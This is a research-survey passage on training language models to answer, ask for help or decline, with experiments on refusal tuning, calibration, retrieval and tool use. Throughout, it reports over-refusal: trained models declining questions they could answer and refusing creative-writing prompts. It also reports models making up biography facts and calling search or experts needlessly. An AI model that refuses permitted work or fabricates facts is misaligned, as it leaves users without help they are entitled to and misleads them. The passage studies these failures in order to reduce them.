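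Fine-tuning minimises the average of the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to the target replies. If *c* is the correctness and *p* is the probability of the right answer, with the rest going to "I don't know", the loss for the question is

$$L(p) = -c\ln p - (1-c)\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest at *p* = *c*, so a model that fits the data perfectly will answer the Han Solo question 60% of the time and abstain the other 40%. One unlucky sample during probing changes the target by ten percentage points, whereas with a cut-off it could reverse the label.

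The gradation appears only if the program samples from the model, because greedy decoding turns the graded targets back into a cut-off of about one half.

Yang and colleagues also tried replies that state a degree of confidence in words. They checked only whether a reply contained an expression of ignorance or a right answer, not whether the stated confidence matched the model's accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) makes that match the training goal. The model should state a number before it answers, and the target is its correctness on that question, so when it says 80%, a sampled answer should have an 80% chance of being right. A greedy answer to a given question is either always right or always wrong, so with greedy decoding the number can be accurate only as an average over many questions.

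### Pairs of better and worse replies

Supervised fine-tuning makes the target reply more likely, but it cannot directly mark another reply as bad. Preference training can, because each example consists of a question, a better reply and a worse one. People usually have to choose the better reply, but *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) describes a way to create the pairs automatically from the probing results by including refusals among the replies compared.

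For the Han Solo question, a developer could rank *Solo* above "I don't know" in one pair and "I don't know" above *Rogue One* in another. The first pair teaches the model that an unnecessary refusal is a mistake, which replacement can't do.

The method then trains a separate reward model to score replies, starting with ordinary pairs about helpfulness. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model in small steps towards replies with higher scores. A weakness is that the reward model has to predict which questions another model can answer, and any errors will carry over into the training.

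### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model has a faint memory of two films. In ten attempts at naming each, it names one correctly five times and the other four times. With a cut-off of one half, the first question is labelled known and the second unknown, although the model's internal state is almost the same for both. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer one and refuse the other. Zhu and colleagues argue that this static conflict causes over-refusal because the model learns to refuse known questions that resemble unknown ones.

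They looked for such conflicts in the vector that the model's last layer produces for each question. They plotted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's vectors for the MMLU test questions in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar vectors close together. The known and unknown questions overlapped heavily.

To put a number on the overlap, they take each unknown question and find the known question whose vector is most similar. The conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS) is the share of unknown questions for which this similarity is above a threshold, which they set at 0.97:

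$$\text{CRSS} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{x_i \in D_{\text{idk}}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{x_j \in D_{\text{van}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > 0.97\Big]$$

$D_{\text{idk}}$ is the set of unknown questions, $D_{\text{van}}$ is the set of known ones, and $r_i$ is the vector for question *i*. If 300 of 1,000 unknown questions have a close match among the known ones, the CRSS is 0.3. The CRSS also depends on the size of the known set, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. A comparison of two ways of building the training data is therefore fair only if both keep about the same number of known questions.

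Zhu and colleagues found high conflict rates across several models and datasets when they split the questions by correctness alone. The rates fell substantially when they also used certainty, keeping the highest-certainty questions above the correctness cut-off and the lowest-certainty questions below it.

This works because certainty depends only on the model's own probabilities. If two questions have nearly the same vector, the model will assign probabilities to their possible answers in much the same way, so their certainties will be similar. One is therefore unlikely to be among the most certain questions while the other is among the least certain. Correctness also depends on the reference answer, which is outside the model, so two near-identical questions can easily fall on opposite sides of a correctness cut-off.

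The filter tends to exclude confident errors, such as replying *Rogue One* ten times out of ten, from the "I don't know" set, even though those are the errors most likely to mislead a user. The Llama 3 procedure instead produced refusals only for questions where the model was consistently wrong.

### Choosing examples by their effect on training

Another way to choose examples is by their gradients, which give the direction and size of the parameter change that training on each example would cause. *GRAIT* (2025) argues that a model's outputs alone are a poor guide to what it knows, so it uses gradients to select the refusal examples and to give some of them more weight than others. It reports fewer wrong answers and better overall results than earlier refusal tuning, while limiting over-refusal.

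Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used gradients to ask which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set affect abstention most. They wrote 300 questions that call for abstention and measured *f*, the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining replies. The influence of a training example *z* estimates how much *f* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training:

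$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the example's gradient, ∇*f* is the gradient of the abstention measure, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. An example has a positive influence if training on it makes abstention more likely.

One example with a strongly negative influence was a user's question about whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", which the original reply answered by confidently discussing their similarities. The examples with a strongly positive influence included a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland.

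Luo and colleagues took 2.5% of the training data from either end of the ranking, changed it in several ways, and repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model for each change. They did this for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or counting them twice changed abstention only a little, and often in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the replies as abstentions made the models abstain much more often on unanswerable questions, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. Rewriting the replies to encourage answering had the opposite effect.

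They also tried choosing the examples that the model represents internally as most unanswerable. Rewriting those as abstentions helped less, probably because many already had abstaining replies. A developer with a limited budget should therefore look for questions that call for abstention but currently have a confident answer.

This evidence is about questions with no known answer or a false premise, which have the same label for every model, so the same examples might not teach a model to abstain on facts that it lacks. The method could also make a model refuse too often. When Luo and colleagues used it to increase a 7B model's refusals of dangerous requests, the model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

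### Keeping the questions far from the line

In An and colleagues' method, the classifier supplies the labels as well as the filter. They probe Qwen3-8B or Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train the classifier on the results. The classifier's input is *x*, the vector that the model's last layer produces at the end of the question, and its output is the probability that the model's answer will be right:

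$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The points where $w^{\top}x + b = 0$ form a flat dividing surface between known and unknown questions. Questions far from it on one side are those the model will very probably get right, and those far away on the other side will probably go wrong. The distance of a question from the surface is

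$$d(x) = \frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

An and colleagues label each remaining training question by which side of the surface it falls on, and keep only the quarter farthest from the surface. They call the questions near the surface the gray zone. In the tenth of the data nearest the surface, the classifier could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC below 0.6.

The table shows the effects of the classifier's labels and the filter separately. Scores use An and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, and the training data contained no Google questions.

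| Training data | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Google | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one graded answer | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Labels from the classifier | 75.7 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Labels from the classifier, farthest quarter only | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Filtering helped in every column, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The classifier's labels alone helped Llama but made Qwen slightly worse on TriviaQA.

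The filter also discards most of the training data. For Qwen on TriviaQA, keeping half of the questions gave a score of 75.6 and keeping an eighth gave 73.4, so the best share to keep balances noisy labels against too few examples. That share could well be different for a smaller dataset.

### How many refusals to include

If the developer relabels every failed question, the model's accuracy determines the proportion of refusals in the training set. LLaMA-7B got 27% of the MMLU test questions right before training, so roughly three quarters of its training replies in the replacement experiment must have been refusals. After training, it answered under 10% of the questions. LLaMA-13B got 41% right before training and answered 43% afterward.

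The proportion of refusals in the training set matters because fine-tuning teaches the model both how common refusals are and what kinds of questions call for them. Suppose half the training examples are refusals, and a well-fitted model has a 40% chance of refusing a certain question, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the developer adds more unknown questions of the same kind until refusals make up 80% of the set, the odds rise fourfold to 8 to 3, and the chance of refusal becomes 73%. With greedy decoding, the model goes from always answering the question to always refusing it, though its knowledge has not changed.

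When the model can't reliably distinguish known questions from unknown ones, most questions will be close to the point where it switches from answering to refusing. If most of the training examples are refusals, the model can then learn to refuse every question.

An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share of known ones. As that share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and on science exam questions, where the model knew many of the answers, and weaker on the Google questions and on SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately difficult. No proportion removed both over-refusal and wrong answers.

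Developers can therefore adjust the proportion to trade one kind of error for the other, much as they can with the cut-off for a "known" label. Changing the cut-off also changes the proportion, so a developer who wants to study either one has to hold the other fixed by dropping examples.

### Telling the model that it may abstain

A developer can also add a line to the prompt that allows the model to say "I don't know", which is a useful baseline because it requires no training. The line had little effect on the older models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, the models refused between 1% and 35% of unanswerable questions when the prompt allowed it.

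The line in the prompt has a larger effect on newer chat models. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct abstained on 50% to 78% of the unanswerable questions in An and colleagues' tests, and Qwen3-8B on 62% to 86%. On one of the three question sets, about made-up entities, Qwen abstained more often with the prompt alone (86%) than after fine-tuning on labels from one graded answer (78%).

On answerable questions, the results depend on the dataset. On TriviaQA, the prompt alone scored 48.8 for Llama and 63.2 for Qwen, far below the 74.4 and 75.0 for the models trained on labels from one answer. On the Google questions, the prompt alone matched the trained Llama model at 58.7 and slightly beat the trained Qwen model, 59.8 to 58.7. Comparing a trained model only with an untrained model that hasn't been told it may abstain will overstate the benefit of training.

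If the developer also includes the line in the training data, it should appear equally often with known and unknown questions. If it appears only before questions paired with refusals, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the line, whatever the question. If the line appears with every question, the developer should also test the model without it, because users won't always include it.

### Long answers

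These methods give each question one label. That makes sense for a question that asks for a film title, but a biography needs dozens of facts, and the model may know the person's profession without knowing where they studied. If it answered the whole request with "I don't know", it would leave out the facts it does know.

Recall Rewrite, a method from Becker and colleagues, labels each claim in a training reply separately:

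1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the reply into single claims and marks those that rely on factual knowledge. The rest, such as opinions or general reasoning, always stay.
2. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini writes five different questions that the claim would answer.
3. The model that will be fine-tuned answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini checks whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it.
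5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions received a supporting answer and at most two received a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

The limit on contradictions makes the rule fairly strict. Suppose every answer either supports or contradicts the claim and the answers are independent. A claim that the model gets right half the time passes about 10% of the time, one that it gets right 80% of the time passes 75% of the time, and one that it gets right 90% of the time passes 95% of the time. The five phrasings also reduce the risk that a claim passes only because one question gave away its answer.

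Becker and colleagues applied this rule to 3,468 prompts and replies written by volunteers. It kept 79% of the factual claims, and they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and had other models split the biographies into claims and check them against those pages. The score in the last column is the average share of supported claims per biography, with a refusal counted as 100% supported.

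| Training replies | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| The model's own replies, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| The model's own replies, minus claims that Wikipedia doesn't support | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Original replies, minus low-confidence claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
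| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The rise from 34.1 to 76.4 comes largely from the refusals. Excluding them, the remaining 248 biographies average about 52, compared with about 34 for the model trained on the original replies. The total number of supported claims also fell by half. Each biography the model wrote had about ten supported claims, the same as before, but the number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 18 to 8. The comparison is still slightly unfair, because the model probably wrote about the better-known people and refused the others. Becker and colleagues checked individual cases and found that the refusals were almost all about people and things on which the ordinary model made up facts. On a second test with more varied topics, some refusals were about well-known subjects.

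The second row of the table shows a risk of training a model on its own output. A model probably can't write down facts it lacks, but it can write down false statements, and training on those did not improve accuracy.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the content of the answers affects refusals. Every version of their training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but they varied the share of factual claims in the answers that were known. When all of these claims were known, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were known, it refused 13, and when none were, it refused 4.

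The same 302 refusals therefore had very different effects. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know seems to contradict the refusals and outweigh them. Even with half of the claims known, the results were much closer to those with none known than to those with all known, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the answers with only known claims were somewhat longer, which Becker and colleagues couldn't control for.

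As a side effect, the training made the model refuse some tasks that require hardly any factual knowledge. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing.

Recall Rewrite needs ten sampled answers for every claim, whereas a short question needs ten in total. Becker and colleagues say that large training sets will require a method that uses less computation. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids labelling claims in advance. During training, the model writes a long answer and another model checks every claim in it. The answer earns a full point only if all the claims are supported, with small deductions for garbled text and for saying too little.

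They trained this on questions that the model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, the kind that An and colleagues' filters throw away. On 100 biography requests, the share of supported claims for Qwen3-4B rose from 29% to 76% in the best version, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The number of supported claims per answer therefore rose from five to about six. A second model, MiMo-7B, improved only from 19% to 27%, and its supported claims per answer fell from nearly four to three. Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the requests and the trained MiMo model about 20%.

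## Labelling for three actions: answer, ask or decline

An "unknown" label doesn't determine whether the model should ask for help or decline. It should ask when the help is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one and the improvement justifies the resources used. To find out whether help improves the answers, the developer has to test the model on each question with and without it.

### What each action is worth

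Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, declining earns 0, and asking costs 0.2 whatever comes of it. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right alone, *h* its chance of being right with help, and *c* the cost of asking. The average scores are

$$\text{answer} = 2p - 1 \qquad \text{ask} = 2h - 1 - c \qquad \text{decline} = 0$$

The label is whichever action scores highest. The table applies this rule to three questions for model B, which has never seen the title of the Han Solo film. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

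| Question | Right alone | Right with a web search | Answer | Ask | Decline | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the first Star Wars film? | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | answer |
| What was the Han Solo spin-off called? | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | ask |
| On what day did the crew film a certain minor scene? | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0 | decline |

A developer who tested the model only on its own would see it fail on the title and the filming date and have no reason to treat them differently. If the model asks about both, it scores 0.5 points over the three questions. If it declines both, it scores 0.8. With the labels in the table, it scores 1.4.

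Asking scores higher than answering when help raises the chance of success by more than *c*/2, which is 10 percentage points here. It scores higher than declining when the chance of success with help is above (1 + *c*)/2, or 60%. If *c* rose to 1 point, perhaps because the helper is a busy person, asking for the film's title would score −0.2 and the best label would become "decline", even though the model had not changed. The label therefore depends on the model, the helper and the penalty for asking.

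These formulas assume that the model always answers after getting help, but it could also decline if the search results weren't useful. If it could always tell when the help had failed, asking would score *h* − *c*, and would beat declining whenever *h* was above 20%. For a question where *h* is 50%, the score for asking would rise from −0.2 to 0.3, and the label would change from "decline" to "ask". No real model judges search results that well, but training a model to judge them better would make it worth asking for help on more questions.

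### Running the second test

1. The developer asks the model each question without help, as in ordinary probing. The share of right answers is the estimate of *p*.
2. The model writes a request, such as a search query. The program sends it to the helper, puts the reply into the prompt and samples the same number of answers. The share of right answers is the estimate of *h*.
3. The developer computes the three scores and labels the question with the best action.
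4. The training reply is an answer, a request or an admission of ignorance, according to the label.

It matters that the model writes its own request and that the developer grades its final answer, because the model may miss a fact that is easy to find by searching if it writes a poor query or trusts the wrong passage.

The second test takes at least as much work as the first, plus the helper's time. Running one search for each of the 78,899 questions that Cheng and colleagues probed is feasible. But a person who spent a minute on each would need about 1,300 hours, so a developer who wants the model to ask people will have to simulate them or use far fewer questions. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the second test is unnecessary for questions that the model already gets right at least 90% of the time, because the benefit of help can't exceed that penalty.

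The labels depend on two noisy estimates, but sampling noise mostly causes mistakes that lose few points. With ten samples in each test, the director question would get the label "ask" about 18% of the time, if the samples are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. That error loses only 0.1 points, because the two actions are worth nearly the same. The filming-date question, where asking instead of declining would lose 0.9 points, would get the label "ask" about once in 10,000 tries. A grader that accepts wrong answers could still cause mistakes that lose many points.

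### Testing the model and the passages

Researchers have come closest to the double test with retrieval-augmented models. In these systems, a program searches a collection of documents for every question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, whether or not the model needs them. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sampled the model's answers without passages and counted a question as known if the share of right answers was above a threshold. They then had GPT-4o judge whether the three Wikipedia passages found for the question contained or directly implied the answer.

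The two tests sort questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. The table shows how many test questions fall into each group for Llama-2-7B, with the two "right alone" groups combined.

| Question set | Right alone | Wrong alone, answer in the passages | Wrong alone, answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (typed into Google) | 244 | 2,125 | 1,241 |
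| TriviaQA | 3,334 | 4,391 | 3,588 |
| WebQuestions | 278 | 882 | 872 |

Among the questions the model failed alone, the passages lacked the answer for 37% of the Google questions, 45% of TriviaQA and 50% of WebQuestions. If a developer labelled every failure "ask", the model would search in vain in those cases. Labelling every failure "decline" would be wrong more often on the first two sets.

Sun and colleagues built 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies from these groups. The better reply was "I don't know" only when both the model and the passages lacked the answer. For those questions, they also listed the right answer among the worse replies, because they considered a right answer without support to be a guess. In the other three groups, the right answer was better and "I don't know" was worse. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs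 without a separate reward model. They also added two terms to the training objective: ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies and a classifier that predicts the group.

They started from a version of Llama-2-7B already tuned to cope with irrelevant passages. To see what each test contributed, they also trained on labels from one test at a time. Overall accuracy in the table is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly when at least one source had the answer or declined when neither did.

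| Source of the labels | Right answers, when the model or passages had the answer | Abstentions, when neither did | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 70.2% | 0% | 46.2% |
| Model tested alone | 32.6% | 71.1% | 45.8% |
| Passages only | 49.4% | 77.3% | 58.9% |
| Both | 63.7% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

Training on labels from the model alone did no better overall than no abstention training. It taught the model to say "I don't know" even when the passages contained the answer. On questions that only the passages could answer, accuracy fell from 62% before training to 23%. Using both tests avoided most of this loss, but the model still gave fewer right answers than before training, and nearly four in ten of its abstentions were on questions that either the model or the passages could answer. Results for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B were similar, with overall accuracy of 64.8%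 and 65.5%.

This differs from the double test because GPT-4o graded whether the passages contained the answer, and nobody graded the answers the model gave with the passages in its prompt. Before abstention training, the model missed 38% of the questions whose answer was only in the passages, so estimating *h* by whether the passages contain the answer overestimates it substantially.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used the same four groups but chose the passages themselves. They sorted questions into the four SliCK categories, using greedy decoding and 16 samples, and treated HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as ones the model should answer. They gave each question ten passages, either all irrelevant or one useful and nine irrelevant.

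Irrelevant passages can make a model refuse a question it would otherwise answer correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model that can correctly say when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended replies "I don't know" after reading a passage about the monobob, a bobsleigh event. They tried several kinds of fine-tuning to prevent this. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions. "Accuracy" counts both right answers and justified refusals.

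| Training | Refused questions it could answer alone (irrelevant passages) | Refused questions it couldn't answer alone (irrelevant passages) | Accuracy, irrelevant passages | Accuracy, one useful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning, no passages in training | 67.8% | 65.1% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant passages in training | 27.0% | 54.1% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
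| Irrelevant passages, plus examples with useful ones | 2.0% | 8.6% | 46.0% | 82.7% |

R-Tuning with labels from the model alone made the model refuse two thirds of the questions it could answer. Training with irrelevant passages worked much better when the test passages were also irrelevant, but gave the worst result when one was useful. That model's training included no examples in which passages let it answer a question it failed alone, so nothing taught it that they could.

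Adding such examples nearly eliminated needless refusals, but the model then hardly refused at all. This is probably because every added example had an answer as its reply, which made refusals a smaller share of the training set. A developer using labels from both tests still has to watch the proportion of each action in the training set.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a form of the double test at answering time, when there is no answer key. Their program measures the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model is confident without them, it gives its own answer. Otherwise the program uses the change in uncertainty to judge whether the passages helped, and considers refusing only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the passages seem to be enough. Compared with a single uncertainty threshold, this rule cut needless refusals from 46% to 18% and raised accuracy from 67.3%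 to 72.9% for the model trained with irrelevant passages. The test prompts contained only irrelevant passages, which the model should always ignore, so these figures don't measure how well the rule recognises useful help.

### Deciding when to call a tool

Research on tool use has mostly relied on the first test alone. In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and scored the model either by how often it was right or by how far its answers agreed. They then set a threshold and trained the model to answer directly on questions that scored above it and to call a tool on those below. The tools were a calculator for arithmetic, a search system for TriviaQA, and a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, for mathematics problems.

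They scored each trained model by its accuracy minus a penalty, α, times the share of questions on which it used the tool. The penalty was 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for the reasoning model. Answering alone scores *p* and calling the tool scores *h* − α, so the tool is better when *h* − *p* exceeds α.

If *h* is about the same for every question, measuring *p* is enough, because the rule becomes a cut-off on *p*. A calculator is nearly always right, so with a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the model should use it on any sum it gets right less than 80% of the time. But search finds some facts easily and others never, as Sun and colleagues' counts show, and a cut-off on *p* sends the model to search for both kinds.

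Xu and colleagues report that their method cut tool use by nearly half compared with letting the model choose, and was about as accurate as calling the tool every time. Labels based on graded answers worked better than labels based on agreement among answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 10,000 training examples by default. A model trained to choose directly needed retraining whenever the penalty for tool calls changed, so they also trained versions that give an answer with a confidence score. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining, but each question takes longer. Neither version can decline, so a question the tool can't help with still gets a tool call and then probably a wrong answer.

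Some papers study this decision within a longer task. *SMART* (2025) uses more than 3,000 questions from three domains and splits the reasoning for each into steps that rely on knowledge and steps that require a tool, a difference that a single label for the whole question would hide. The dataset contrasts areas where models do well with areas where they struggle, which suggests that its labels describe models in general more than one particular model. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (2025) trains agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) to correct themselves in some situations and look up knowledge in others.

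A model may also have more than one helper. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small model passes a question to a larger one, which passes it to a human expert if uncertainty remains high. The paper measures each model's computation as its size multiplied by a weighted count of the words it reads and writes, so a 70-billion-parameter helper uses almost nine times as much as an 8-billion-parameter one for the same text. The developer still has to decide how many points to deduct for that computation and for the expert's time.

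Language models often ask for help even when the prompt shows that asking will lower their score, so giving a model the scoring rules and letting it decide, though simpler, may not be enough. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The prompt gave an expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for consulting them. At the largest deduction, even a right answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points at best, so guessing was always better. The models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly asked on more than half of the questions at that deduction.

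The models also barely changed how often they asked when the help got better. When asking was free and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the best policy would have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual change was between −4 and +6 points. Difficulty with arithmetic explained only part of this failure. In a separate test, models picked the better action 59% to 69% of the time when given the accuracy and cost, and 83% to 99.7% of the time when given the expected scores for both actions. But supplying those scores during question answering made the models' own answers less accurate.

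You et al. fine-tuned three small models to make the choice, which reduced the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%. But the trained models were less consistent when the prompt described equally valuable help in different ways. In another experiment, a separate rule chose between a model's own answer and one from Qwen3-32B, and earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per TriviaQA question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well as one that used its confidence on each question, so all of the gain came from comparing average accuracy and the points deducted for help. The models stated their confidence in words, and labels from repeated sampling might carry more information about individual questions, but that would need testing.

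### How much of the evidence is about asking

Most published evidence on model-specific labels concerns abstention, from the early tuning papers to most later methods for filtering and weighting examples. Sun and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues supply passages without the model asking for them, so even their models learn only to answer or decline. Xu and colleagues and You and colleagues train models to ask, but their models can't decline.

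None of these experiments tests one model alone and with help, grades its answers both times, and then trains it to choose among answering, asking and declining. The worked example combines parts that researchers have tested separately. The combination seems likely to work, since two-test labels did much better than single-test labels for declining, but balancing the proportions of three actions could be harder than balancing two.

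### When any model would have to ask

The strongest evidence on asking comes from tasks where any model would lack the information it needs. As with the dog's weight, the labels come from the task, not from probing the model, but it still matters whom the model asks. For example, a user who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the US state, and only the user can say which.

Models with a search tool often search when they don't need to. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. For questions that lacked a detail or were ambiguous, abstention fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. The computation used per correct response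 doubled. An "ask" label that doesn't distinguish searching from asking the user would encourage unnecessary searches.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 programming and database tasks in which the agent has to ask a person. Annotators added three to five *blockers* to each originally complete task by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. In one database task, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick they must be. That threshold isn't in the agent's files, and the annotators rejected blockers that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching.

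Each task also had to pass two checks. Reference models could solve it at most 5% of the time without the option of asking, and at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. These checks establish that the task itself requires help, not just that a particular model does. In the Han Solo example, model A should answer and model B should search. In the pit-stop example, both should ask, and so should a much better model.

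When an agent asks a question, a separate language model checks whether the question concerns one of the blockers. If it does, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the agent by the harmonic mean of the share of its questions that were relevant and the share of blockers it resolved. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

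On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. It resolved 61% of the blockers, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and it resolved 14% of the blockers. On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. These were leading models in early 2026, so the difficulty isn't confined to small open models, though newer models may do better.

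The need for help often appears only after the agent has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description, without access to the database, it resolved 11% of the blockers. The developer therefore has to label the step at which the need appears, rather than the opening request.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on 120 tasks. The agent gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Under the per-question points alone, asking is worthwhile when a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, and the final reward lowers that threshold. This scheme seems sensible for tasks that nobody can finish without asking, but it would produce a lot of questions in ordinary work.

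Training improved both the questions and the success rate. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general skill of noticing uncertainty it can't resolve. That may be right, but each test used only 30 tasks, and the same annotation scheme produced the blockers in both domains, so the model may partly have learned what such blockers look like. It also had no reason to learn the limits of its own memory, because no model could have known the answers.

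### What a useful request contains

A stock sentence such as "I don't know" doesn't tell a helper what the model needs. If model B asks for "help with a film question", the helper has to ask which film. A search engine can answer "Title of the Star Wars spin-off about Han Solo". A model that asks for the dog's weight should also say that it already has the dose per kilogram, so that the owner knows nothing else is missing.

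In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to name the missing information when it declines to answer. One of their problems is to find the value of *x*² + *y*, with *y* left undefined. A refusal is useful if the model asks for *y*, but asking for something else is no better than just saying "I don't know". The labels come from the question, so the method doesn't cover facts that only a particular model lacks.

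Training began with fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of clarification, followed by reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its clarification matched a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1. Correctly formatted replies earned an extra point on both types of question.

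| Model | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and named the missing piece | Refused answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 without the clarification reward | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
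| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 33.8% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 58.3% |

The last row shows why a developer should measure refusals and clarifications separately. Llama refused a third of the unanswerable questions but never identified what was missing. The prompt with five examples accounted for most of the small model's improvement, and the clarification reward added only about five percentage points. Most of the remaining improvement came from the fine-tuning stage, since without it the model refused and gave a correct clarification on only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions.

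The penalty for refusing answerable questions mattered more. Without it, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell to 46.1%, below that of the untrained model.

In this experiment, nobody replied to the clarifications. The model earned points for matching a reference explanation and never had to use the missing information. A developer can check a request more directly by sending it to the helper and grading the answer the model gives after reading the reply. If the model asks the dog's owner for the right detail and then multiplies wrongly, the request was good but *h* is still low.

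## Measuring the trained model and spotting blanket refusal

Probing the original model on the test questions shows which ones it knew before training. The trained model then answers or declines each question. The table shows the outcomes, as percentages of all TriviaQA test questions, for the version of Llama-2-7b-chat that Cheng and colleagues trained on its own labels.

| | Answered | Declined | Total |
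|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | 26 | 19 | 45 |
| Unknown before training | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The over-refusals are in the top row, where the model declined 19 of every 45 questions it had known how to answer. In the bottom row, it answered 9 of every 55 questions it should have declined.

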